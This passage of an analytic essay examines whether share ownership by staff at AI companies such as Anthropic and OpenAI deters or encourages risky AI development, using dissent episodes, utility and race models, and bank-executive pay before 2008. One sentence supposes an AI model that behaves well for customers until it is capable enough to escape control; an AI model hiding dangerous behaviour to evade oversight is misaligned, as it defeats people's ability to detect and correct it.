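Hubinger was more likely to lose money through regulation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, although paddo notes that he had begun drafting it before Coxon resigned. A legal pause could cost Anthropic's shareholders far more than any single statement, so supporting Coxon in public carried some financial risk. That risk was small for any one speaker, because Congress was unlikely to act on one researcher's post.

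Speaking was also safer that week than it would have been a year earlier. Days before, OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had said that AI was speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (quoted in Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

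Others followed Hubinger, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected nine warnings from those few days, including Coxon's. Anna Wang of Anthropic called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". If so, many people had held it for some time without saying so publicly, and Zeteo asked what had taken them so long.

Their holdings can't have changed much overnight, so money alone doesn't explain why they spoke on 9 September and not on 7 September. But their chance of being dismissed for it had probably fallen. The average Anthropic employee held $16 million in unvested RSUs at the listing price. If Hubinger's reply cut the risk of dismissal from one in a hundred to one in a thousand (both probabilities are invented), the expected cost of speaking fell from $160,000 to $16,000. Unvested shares may therefore have kept people quiet until it was safe, but ordinary shyness about being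 first would explain the rush of agreement equally well.

One Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, did mention his shares. He wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would do the same. Zeteo asked whether they still would once the listing had made them rich. Thomas may well have meant it, but nobody can offer him that trade. A researcher who objects to a launch faces a much worse one, because she may lose her shares for a very small chance of changing anything.

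### How much the episodes prove

Dissent counts most when the speaker still works at the company, gives her name, and asks, against her employer's wishes, for something that would lower the value of her own shares.

| Episode | Serving staff who gave their names | Likely effect on their own shares if they had got their way | Employer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | One | Very small | OpenAI had already dropped its threat to vested equity |
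| Brief against OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | None | A loss for any former staff who still held equity | Opposed |
| Letters on military use, 2026 | About half of the first 450 | Unclear at OpenAI, negligible at Google | Both companies signed contracts |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Up to 1,171 | A loss if it led to a slowdown, but rivals would slow too | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| Hubinger's reply, 2026 | One | Unclear, since he asked for nothing | Chief executive largely agreed with Coxon |
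| OpenAI safety staff's posts, 2026 | Two | A loss, shared with rivals | Unknown |

None of these meets all four conditions. The two OpenAI safety staff who supported Coxon come closest, because they wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down while their own was preparing to go public. Like Gao, they were talking about the whole industry.

A sceptic can therefore accept all these episodes and still believe that shares keep people quiet. She can argue that few people speak out, that the boldest had often already left, and that companies tolerate criticism that changes nothing. Anthropic may even benefit from such criticism, because letting its head of alignment science admit to having no plan makes it look honest to recruits and regulators. The best reply is that stakes worth millions did not stop some people from telling the public that their work might kill everyone,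 though this doesn't show whether shareholders would demand something expensive.

It would be much better evidence if staff who held shares had delayed a release over safety, but there is no well-known example. The closest staff successes, over Project Maven and OpenAI's reworked Pentagon deal, were about who may use a technology, not when a company finishes it. Anthropic did delay training its next model in November, but Amodei announced the delay himself and didn't attribute it to pressure from staff.

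Many staff who object to their company's plans and keep their shares probably never appear in the public record. Safety teams exist partly to find reasons for delay, and they raise most of their objections in meetings. A tester who persuades her manager to hold a model back for two weeks has no reason to write an open letter about it.

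## Whether owning shares gives staff a reason to avoid catastrophe

The most hopeful view of share-based pay at AI companies is that staff with valuable shares have a strong reason not to ruin their company. For example, a tester who persuades her manager to hold a model back for two weeks saves herself a lot of money if the model would have caused a disaster that ruined the company.

The argument is stronger at an AI company than at most others. Much of a $1.5 trillion valuation reflects profits that investors expect years from now, so a disaster in 2030 would destroy most of what staff own. Staff can't easily avoid that loss by selling early, because vesting and the lock-up keep part of their wealth in the company. After a disaster, an engineer on a flat salary could look for another job, but one with shares would also lose her savings. Staff with shares should therefore look harder for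 danger than staff without them, and report it sooner.

How much reason owning shares gives staff to avoid a disaster depends on who the disaster would harm. A scandal that hurts one company, an accident that brings heavy regulation, and an event that kills most people are very different cases.

### A scandal at one company

Suppose Anthropic released a model that leaked its customers' private files, and its shares fell by 20 per cent as customers left for rivals. The average employee's $43.9 million stake would shrink by almost $9 million.

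Owning shares gives staff a good reason to avoid carelessness when the company's owners bear much of the resulting harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which developers who skip safety steps move faster but risk a setback that affects only them. The risk grows with the number of steps they skip.

### An accident that brings regulation

Suppose one company's AI agents shut down hospitals across a country, and governments respond by restricting every AI company. The company's shareholders would lose money, but patients would suffer far more, and rivals would bear part of the cost of the new rules.

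Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, widens the gap between the harm a company causes and what its shareholders lose. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of harm, its victims can recover at most $1 trillion and must bear the other $4 trillion. A precaution that made such an accident one percentage point less likely would prevent $50 billion of harm on average but save shareholders only $10 billion. If the precaution cost $20 billion, shareholders who cared only about their money would refuse to pay for it.

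Legal scholars call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to compensate its victims, which leads it to take too little care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether AI companies would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion, an amount that insurers could mostly cover. Anthropic would not be, since $20 billion is about 2 per cent of a $1 trillion valuation. Its owners therefore have good reason to prevent an accident of that size. But once the damages exceed the company's value, its owners lose no more if the accident gets worse.

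*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, points out that despite limited liability, several legal doctrines can make a company's owners liable for harm it causes. These doctrines would probably not apply to an engineer who owns 0.001 per cent of the company and had no say in the decision that caused the harm.

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held AI developers mainly responsible for preventing harm but thought the public was most vulnerable to it. Responsibility and vulnerability are divided in the same way in aviation and medicines, but aviation regulators don't rely on engineers' shareholdings to keep planes safe.

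Fear of regulation can also give shareholders bad incentives. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September 2026, after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The senators were discussing a law that would make companies demonstrate reasonable precautions. A shareholder who expects bad news to lower share prices has a reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep a near miss quiet. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for criminal as well as civil liability. Criminal penalties could work differently, since limited liability doesn't protect anyone from imprisonment.

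### A catastrophe that kills most people

If AI killed most people, there would be no courts to award damages, no market to sell shares in, and no use for cash. Investors can't protect themselves from this by selling, so they have little reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares because of extinction risk. Staff who own shares can lose money when a scandal looks likely, because investors expect to live through it and will pay less for the shares, but a higher risk of extinction would do little to lower the price.

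Owning shares adds very little to an employee's reasons to avoid extinction. Employees already have a strong reason to avoid it because they would die, and this applies equally to an engineer on a flat salary.

Defenders of the argument can reply that precautions overlap, because a company that tests its models thoroughly to avoid embarrassment may also find a flaw that could have killed people. This is a fair point, and probably the best reason to think that shareholders' caution helps with the largest risks. That caution helps least with a model that behaves well for customers and becomes dangerous only once it is capable enough to escape control, since such a model might be very profitable until then.

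### How much risk a selfish shareholder would accept

A simple model shows how shares can encourage staff to race while the wish to stay alive discourages it. Suppose an engineer cares only about herself and can choose her company's pace. At the slow pace, her shares have a 20 per cent chance of paying $40 million and otherwise pay nothing. The fast pace raises that chance to 30 per cent but adds a probability *d* of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

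To compare money with death, an employee needs to put a value on her own life. American regulators estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying values her life at $13 million by this measure. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

If each extra dollar matters to her as much as the last, the slow pace is worth $21 million (13 + 0.2 × 40) and the fast pace is worth $25 million (13 + 0.3 × 40) if she survives. Let *d* be the added chance that the fast pace kills everyone. The two paces are worth the same to her when 21 = (1 − *d*) × 25, which gives *d* = 16 per cent, so she would accept an added risk of up to 16 per cent for an average of $4 million more if she survives.

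That figure is too high for most people, because a first million changes someone's life much more than a fortieth. A more realistic formula, in which each further million matters less, sets her utility, or level of wellbeing, at ln(*W*/2) + 6.5, where *W* is her wealth in millions of dollars and death counts as zero. If she has $2 million apart from her shares, her utility is 6.5, rising at a rate of 0.5 per extra million, so her life is still worth 6.5 ÷ 0.5 = $13 million to her.

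If the shares pay out, her wealth rises to $42 million and her utility to 9.54. Her average utility is 7.11 at the slow pace and 7.41 at the fast pace if she survives. Once the risk of death is included, the two paces are equally good for her when *d* is about 4 per cent. If she already had $20 million in the bank, she would accept a *d* of only about 1 per cent, because the same payout would improve her life less and she would have a better life to lose.

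Selling shares can weaken an employee's incentive to race. Suppose she sells half her shares for $5 million, about the expected value of a one-in-four chance of $20 million.

| The engineer's position | Highest added risk she would accept |
|---|---|
| $2 million, and shares that may pay $40 million | 4.1% |
| The same, but half the shares vanish | 3.3% |
| She sells half the shares for $5 million | 1.7% |
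| $20 million, and shares that may pay $40 million | 1.2% |
| She sells all the shares | 0% |

Most of the fall from 4.1 to 1.7 per cent comes from her having more cash, since losing half her shares without payment would lower the figure much less. If she sells everything, she gains nothing from the fast pace and has no financial reason to accept any added danger.

In this model, shares make her more willing to risk a catastrophe. They would make her more cautious only if speed didn't raise their value, because she would then have more to lose and nothing to gain from speed. That condition may hold for a short delay like Anthropic's in November, but hardly for dropping out of the race.

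The model also assumes that she can choose the pace. Suppose instead that her objection has a one-in-10,000 chance of slowing the company, and that the fast pace adds a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Objecting then improves her own chance of survival by one in 100,000, which is worth $130 to her. The expected loss from possible dismissal in the earlier example, $40,000, is about 300 times as large. The free-rider problem therefore weakens a junior employee's selfish reasons for both caution and speed.

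Few people are as selfish as this engineer. If she valued her family's survival as much as her own, the 4 per cent would fall to about 2 per cent. But a 2 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million deaths on average, and she would still be counting only her own death and her family's.

### When everyone shares the gains

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses the same kind of formula to work out how much danger a whole society should accept. He assumes that AI raises everyone's income by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises incomes 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not use the AI at all.

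The answer depends a lot on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones also tries a curve on which it loses value faster, so that even infinite income could improve life only by a limited amount. On that curve, society should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. The engineer with $2 million would accept a risk of only 1.4 per cent for her shares, and with $20 million about 0.1 per cent. In Jones's model too, richer people are less willing to gamble, because their lives are already good and more money adds little.

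The engineer's trade-off is much worse for everyone else than the one Jones describes, in which a society accepts a risk to raise the incomes of all its members. She exposes everyone to a risk to improve her own chance of a payout, though her company's products may benefit other people too.

Jones also finds that the rich have less reason for caution if AI would lengthen their lives, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra money. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 instead of 100, the one-off extinction risk worth accepting on the sharper curve would rise from about 5 per cent to 29 per cent. An engineer who expects AI to cure the diseases that would otherwise kill her therefore has a selfish reason to hurry, whether or not she owns shares.

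### Why a shared danger doesn't stop a race

Competition makes the shareholder's choice more dangerous. Suppose three companies each have an engineer with $2 million and the same shares, and each company would add a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe by speeding up. Each engineer would accept that risk, because it is below the 4.1 per cent she would tolerate. But if all three companies speed up, the added risk is almost 9 per cent, which each engineer would have refused. Her chance of a payout is roughly the same as before, because no company has gained on the others.

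*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, giving every team 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally, so every team has the same reason to avoid one as a shareholder would.

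The teams still race. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and capabilities range evenly from 0 to *μ*. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the level of safety and *e* is how much the team prefers its own win to a rival's if there is no disaster. The added risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time with *n* equal teams. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

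With *μ* and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and so run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Five teams run an 80 per cent risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears with two teams and falls to 60 per cent with five. Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk, from 50 to 67 per cent with two teams and an enmity of 1.

Owning shares in their employer plausibly increases staff's enmity toward rival companies. An engineer whose wealth is all in one company could lose most of it if a rival wins, while someone with equal stakes in every AI company would lose much less. But enmity can also have causes other than pay. A researcher who owns no shares may still dread a rival's success if she thinks that rival is reckless.

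The model is very simple, since real companies don't choose their safety level just once, and the company in second place can still make a great deal of money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for this in its model of the race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company has some value even if it loses, plus a chance at a prize that depends on how early it finishes. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

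When three companies race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. So if the companies could act together, concern for their own value would make them very cautious. When they act separately, each company counts only a third of the danger it creates but keeps the full benefit of getting ahead.

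Gan separates these two causes. If speed no longer helped a company win the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If each company still competed for the prize but counted all the danger it created, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. These figures are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race as fast as that example assumes. The model therefore isn't evidence that real companies will race this fast, but it shows that fear of losing everything doesn't by itself prevent them from doing so.

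The companies in Gan's model care only about money, but the people who run real companies also want to live. If each company valued survival itself as much as everything it expected to earn, a rough estimate from his formulas is that the racing risk would fall from 75 per cent but still be about 49 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the players race however large the catastrophe is. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever went first, so it doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. This assumes the catastrophe is about as likely if one side holds back. If holding back lowers the total risk, as in Gan's model, even a selfish player has some reason to do it.

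### What bank chiefs owned before 2008

The 2008 financial crisis tested whether owning many shares makes leaders careful. Many banks collapsed or needed rescuing, and their chief executives owned a lot of shares in them.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers 98 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay. A 1 per cent rise in the share price made him about $500,000 richer. At Anthropic's listing, the same rise would have made the average employee $439,000 richer, so the average employee's stake was comparable to that of a bank's chief executive before the crisis.

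Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks did worse when their chief executives had more money in the bank's shares, which is evidence against the idea that owning shares makes leaders careful. A dollar stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a share return about 9.6 percentage points lower, after allowing for the bank's size and several other differences.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no sign that the chief executives reduced their holdings ahead of the crisis, and no record of them hedging against a fall. The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million each on their shares, with a median of $5.1 million. The study suggests that they took risks they sincerely but wrongly thought would benefit shareholders.

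The link between bank chiefs' large holdings and their banks' losses doesn't prove that the holdings caused the losses. Confident people may both keep more shares and take more risks. The result also depends on measuring stakes in dollars. The percentage of the bank that its chief owned didn't clearly predict its returns, and neither did the stakes of the next four executives. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a large stake prevents recklessness. A shareholder can only avoid a danger she recognises, and a self-serving belief could stop her from recognising it.

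### What Bear Stearns and Lehman executives had already cashed out

Commentators often argued that pay couldn't have encouraged risk-taking at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that failed in 2008, because the chief executives, James Cayne and Richard Fuld, each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann replied in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that this ignored the money executives had already taken out. They added up the bonuses and share sales of the top five executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008, in January 2009 dollars.

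| Top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of holdings left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Net gain over the period | $664 million | $413 million |

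Shareholders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers who held on throughout lost most of their money, while both firms' executive teams came out well ahead. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, gained about $222 million over the period. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns for most of it, gained only about $28 million because he had started with so many shares and kept most of them.

Both banks made executives wait five years before they could sell most of the shares they received as pay. This did little to keep long-serving executives focused on the distant future, because each year they could sell another year's shares. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that executives had a reason to lift short-term results even if it raised the risk of a later collapse, but they acknowledge that the study can't show that executives acted on it. The executives would have been much richer if their banks had survived,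 and the shares they kept show that they didn't see the collapse coming.

The effect of selling shares depends on timing, which is why it seems to encourage risk at these banks and discourage it in the engineer's case. Once she has sold shares, she has less to gain from the next gamble. But if she still holds them and knows she can sell soon, a gamble is more attractive, because she may collect the gain and leave the loss to whoever buys her shares. For example, an Anthropic employee who sells shares in February loses nothing on them if a model released in January causes a scandal in July.

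An AI executive could spend her cash before an extinction, even though she couldn't keep it afterward. Fuld, by contrast, kept his after Lehman failed. If a reckless launch led to catastrophe ten years later, she could still enjoy the money from shares sold in the first year for nine years. The engineer's model leaves this out because it treats the payout and the catastrophe as simultaneous. The longer the delay between them, the more risk a selfish shareholder would accept.

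## Shares pledged or given to charity

The engineer in those examples wants a high share price so she can spend the money on herself. But about half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity, and the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their stakes. Money they won't keep can still bias them, because someone who wants to pay for malaria nets also wants her shares to be worth a lot.

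### Promises, transfers and completed gifts

A person who publicly promises to give away her shares still owns them and can change her mind. If she moves them into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, she can't take them back. But if the fund keeps the shares, the amount she can recommend for her favourite causes still rises and falls with the share price. Her gift is complete when a working charity owns the shares or the cash.

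| What has happened to the shares | Can she still spend the money on herself? | Does the share price still affect how much her gift can do? |
|---|---|---|
| She has promised to give them away | Yes | Yes |
| A donor-advised fund holds them | No | Yes |
| A donor-advised fund has sold them | No | No |
| A charity holds them | No | Yes |
| A charity has sold them | No | No |

Giving the shares away ends her personal gain, but her gift depends on the price until somebody sells them.

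Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The money may then take years to reach charities because, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out, donor-advised funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year.

### What Anthropic adds

Anthropic matches the shares its staff pledge to charity. Canelakes, citing plan documents filed with the prospectus, reports that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. People who follow the scheme say that the dividing line is the end of 2024, and that earlier hires can have up to half of their grant matched and later hires up to a quarter. If an early employee gives $1 million of stock within her limit, charity therefore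 receives $4 million.

The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, valued at $95 a share, and that this would draw about $53 billion in matches, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged. If all the pledged stock qualifies for a match, about two-thirds of it must get the three-to-one rate.

The match costs the company no cash, but it leaves other shareholders owning a smaller part of the business. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for charitable giving. TechCrunch estimates that the matching shares come to about 3 per cent of the company, so colleagues who pledged nothing bear part of the cost. Anthropic pays the match in non-voting Class N stock, which gives the charities no say in how fast the company moves.

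In October 2026 Anthropic also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which it wholly owns, so it has not yet given these shares to anyone outside the company. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) found that Anthropic had not decided how the fund would work or who would choose its beneficiaries.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) states that the board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price. At that price the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion. The fund would have about $150 billion if the price rose by half and the board added the full 2 per cent, and about $35 billion if the price fell by half.

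An even chance of either outcome would give the fund about $93 billion on average, while ordinary shareholders would gain nothing on average. The fund's payoff therefore has some of the convexity of a stock option. A director who cares about the fund's causes has more reason to gamble on the share price than one who thinks only about ordinary shares.

The largest charitable holding in OpenAI belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not to staff. The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.025% of the holding's value. If the foundation's safety committee halted a model's release, the foundation could lose a lot of money.

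### The co-founders' 80 per cent

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei presented the co-founders' pledge as a response to the danger that AI would concentrate wealth in too few hands. The promise in the prospectus covers "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic", as quoted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), though news reports often say they will give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The difference is probably small, because most of what they own is Anthropic stock.

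The seven hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price. Less than a month earlier, Sataua had valued it at $79 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. Its value rose by $33 billion although no one had pledged a larger share of their stake.

Canelakes reports that, in the prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders haven't fixed when they will give or to whom, and some of their shares could stay locked up for up to a year after the listing. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The co-founders may well keep their word, but they can still spend the money on themselves.

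Anthropic says that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). By a rough count, the public benefit fund accounts for 5 per cent of the company, staff pledges and matches for nearly 5 per cent, and the seven co-founders' pledges for about 8 per cent. The co-founders could therefore withdraw more than two-fifths of the total.

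The co-founders would lose very little power by keeping the promise. Lichtenberg notes that each of them can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how to cast the controlling Class F vote. They would also stay extremely rich. A co-founder who gives away 80 per cent of a $20 billion stake keeps $4 billion, and would lose $40 million if the share price fell by 1 per cent.

### An employee who has pledged 80 per cent

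The case for pledges is that they reduce an employee's personal stake in the share price. Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested shares, all from her original grant, and has pledged 80 per cent of them. She expects to keep $2 million. If the share price halves before anyone sells, she loses $1 million, compared with $5 million if she had pledged nothing. Her charities lose the other $4 million, and the match makes their loss much larger.

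| Her pledge | What she loses if the price halves | What her charities lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | Nothing |
| 80 per cent, with no match | $1 million | $4 million |
| 80 per cent, with a quarter of her grant matched one-to-one | $1 million | $5.25 million |
| 80 per cent, with half of her grant matched three-to-one | $1 million | $11.5 million |

The pledge removes four-fifths of her personal financial stake in the share price, which should matter a good deal if she mainly wants a bigger house. Someone who pledged reluctantly, or because her colleagues did, may hardly think about the $11.5 million.

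If she does care about her charities, the pledge can give her a larger stake in the share price than she had before. With the three-to-one match, this happens if she values a dollar given to charity at more than about 35 cents kept for herself. With the one-to-one match, the threshold is about 76 cents. She probably exceeds both thresholds, because at least the last $3 million of her pledge is unmatched, and she is unlikely to have pledged that part unless she valued a dollar given about as much as a dollar kept.

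Planning to give shares away changes the cost of resigning in the same way. The engineer in the earlier example would forfeit $6 million in unvested shares by leaving after a year. If she had planned to give away 80 per cent of them, only $1.2 million of the loss would be hers. She could afford to leave much more easily, but she would be taking $4.8 million away from causes she believes in, plus any matching donations. A conscientious person might find that harder to give up than her own money.

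### Wanting a high price for other people's sake

An employee can sincerely want a company's share price to rise because of what the money will do for others. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influences many technology donors, told Pollard that the new AI wealth was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. An employee who agrees with him has a serious moral reason to hope that Anthropic's shares do well.

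An engineer who has pledged her shares to charity may also be less suspicious of her own motives. An engineer who notices that she wants a launch to go ahead because it will pay for a boat has an obvious warning that her judgement may be off, but one who wants it to pay for a clinic may feel that she is simply being responsible. People can form self-serving beliefs without profiting personally, as the Princeton and Dartmouth football fans showed. Nobody has measured whether charitable money biases AI staff as much as money they would keep.

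An employee who has pledged her shares to charity may be more willing to take risks with them. A second million dollars would improve her own life less than the first, but a second million donated for malaria nets does about as much good as the first. So a risk that would be foolish with her savings can look sensible with her donations. However, thousands of her colleagues own the same shares and many support the same causes. If the price collapsed, those causes would lose many donors' gifts at once, which weakens the case for taking the risk.

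The best defence of pledges is that a consistent altruist must also count the harm that racing would do to other people, whereas the selfish engineer counted only her own death. Someone who wants to save strangers from malaria should also want to save them from AI, and simple arithmetic shows how strongly this favours caution.

At the offer price, the Public Benefit Fund, the staff pledges with their matches and the co-founders' pledges are together worth about $248 billion. If a delay lowered the share price by 1 per cent, charity would lose about $2.5 billion. On the optimistic assumption that charities could spend that much and still save a life for every $5,000, the lost money would have saved about 500,000 lives. But the delay would save more lives on average than the money if it lowered the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by more than 1 in 16,000.

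So an altruist who thinks the danger is anywhere near as large as many Anthropic employees do should accept a delay that reduces it even slightly. She would make the wrong choice only if she underestimated how much safer the delay would make people. But nobody can measure a risk as small as 1 in 16,000, so she could convince herself that a particular six-week delay would make no difference and never see evidence that she was wrong.

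### A donor who funds AI safety

The hardest case is an employee who will give her money to AI safety research. She can argue that a higher share price would reduce the danger because it would fund more of that research. By her reasoning, racing could be worthwhile if the extra research lowered the risk by more than racing raised it.

Staff pledges and their matches were worth about $66 billion at the offer price. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose a faster pace would raise the share price by 10 per cent, adding $6.6 billion, and a third of that would go to AI safety. Suppose also that each extra $1 billion for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The extra $2.2 billion would lower the risk by 0.22 points, so an employee should favour the faster pace only if it added less risk than that. As before, her small influence on the company doesn't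 change the comparison.

The first $1 billion would probably help more than the last. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety and other causes, has directed just over $8 billion across all its causes since 2014. An extra $2.2 billion for safety alone would be hard to spend well, especially quickly. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

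Racing also leaves less time in which the research could help. If the faster pace brings dangerous AI in four years instead of five, the donor has 10 per cent more money but 20 per cent less time. The lost year also affects all the research that other people were already funding.

Her argument works best if rivals would build dangerous AI on the same date whatever her company did. Her company's speed would then affect who earned the profits but add almost no danger, and it would be better for the profits to go to people who fund safety. This is the "better us than them" belief again, and a donor who holds shares has both a charitable and a personal reason to find it convincing. The belief is harder to accept if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves itself. Her shares would then rise largely because the company had built the kind of AI her grants are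 meant to make safe.

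## AI company shares held by safety funders, advisers and officials

An employee who plans to fund AI safety research wants a high share price so that she can give more. The public trusts outsiders who fund safety research, test models or write the rules partly because they don't work for an AI company. But some of them are in a similar position to the employee, because they have owned AI shares or depend on someone who does.

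Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge a matter fairly and stand to gain or lose from the result. A person can have one without doing anything wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as its case reaches her court, even if she would have ruled the same way without them.

Suppose an official who owns $1 million of Anthropic shares must decide whether her department should buy Anthropic's models. She could recuse herself and let a colleague decide, or divest by selling or giving up the shares and then decide with no financial stake. She could also disclose the shares and still decide, which lets others discount her opinion, or get a waiver, which is official permission to decide while keeping the shares. Disclosure and waivers leave her with the same financial reason to favour Anthropic.

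### Two investors who also fund safety work

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part, according to EA Forum's *Anthropic*. Both men also fund much of the research and campaigning meant to keep companies like Anthropic careful.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at about $500 million and quoted Tuna as saying the move would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" and let them put any large return back into philanthropy. They own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

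At Anthropic's offer price, the stake was worth roughly $10 billion if the $500 million estimate dates from when the couple moved it, or about $3.5 billion if it dates from the autumn of 2025, when investors valued the company at $183 billion. Forbes put the couple's other wealth, including their foundation, at about $21 billion, so Anthropic shares may make up between a seventh and a third of what they have to give away.

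Even so, Moskovitz told the New York Times on the day of the listing that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, as quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Few Anthropic employees have named the company and asked for something that could lower the value of its shares, but unlike them, he had no job there to lose. His spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that holds his shares, so outsiders can't check which organisations depend on them.

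Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He hasn't published the size of his Anthropic stake. He signed the March 2023 open letter that asked every AI company to pause training its most powerful systems for six months. The pause would have held back Anthropic, which he partly owned.

### Whether investing buys safety

Tallinn has defended his policy in online discussions. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors who cared less about safety. He also says that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs it most if AI advances quickly.

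AI shares are a kind of hedge for a donor who funds safety work. Suppose she puts $100 million into them. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise tenfold and she has $1 billion for safety work when it is most urgent. If progress stalls, the shares lose half their value and she has $50 million, but the work can wait. If she had kept cash, she would have $100 million either way. She can hold these shares and still hope that AI advances slowly.

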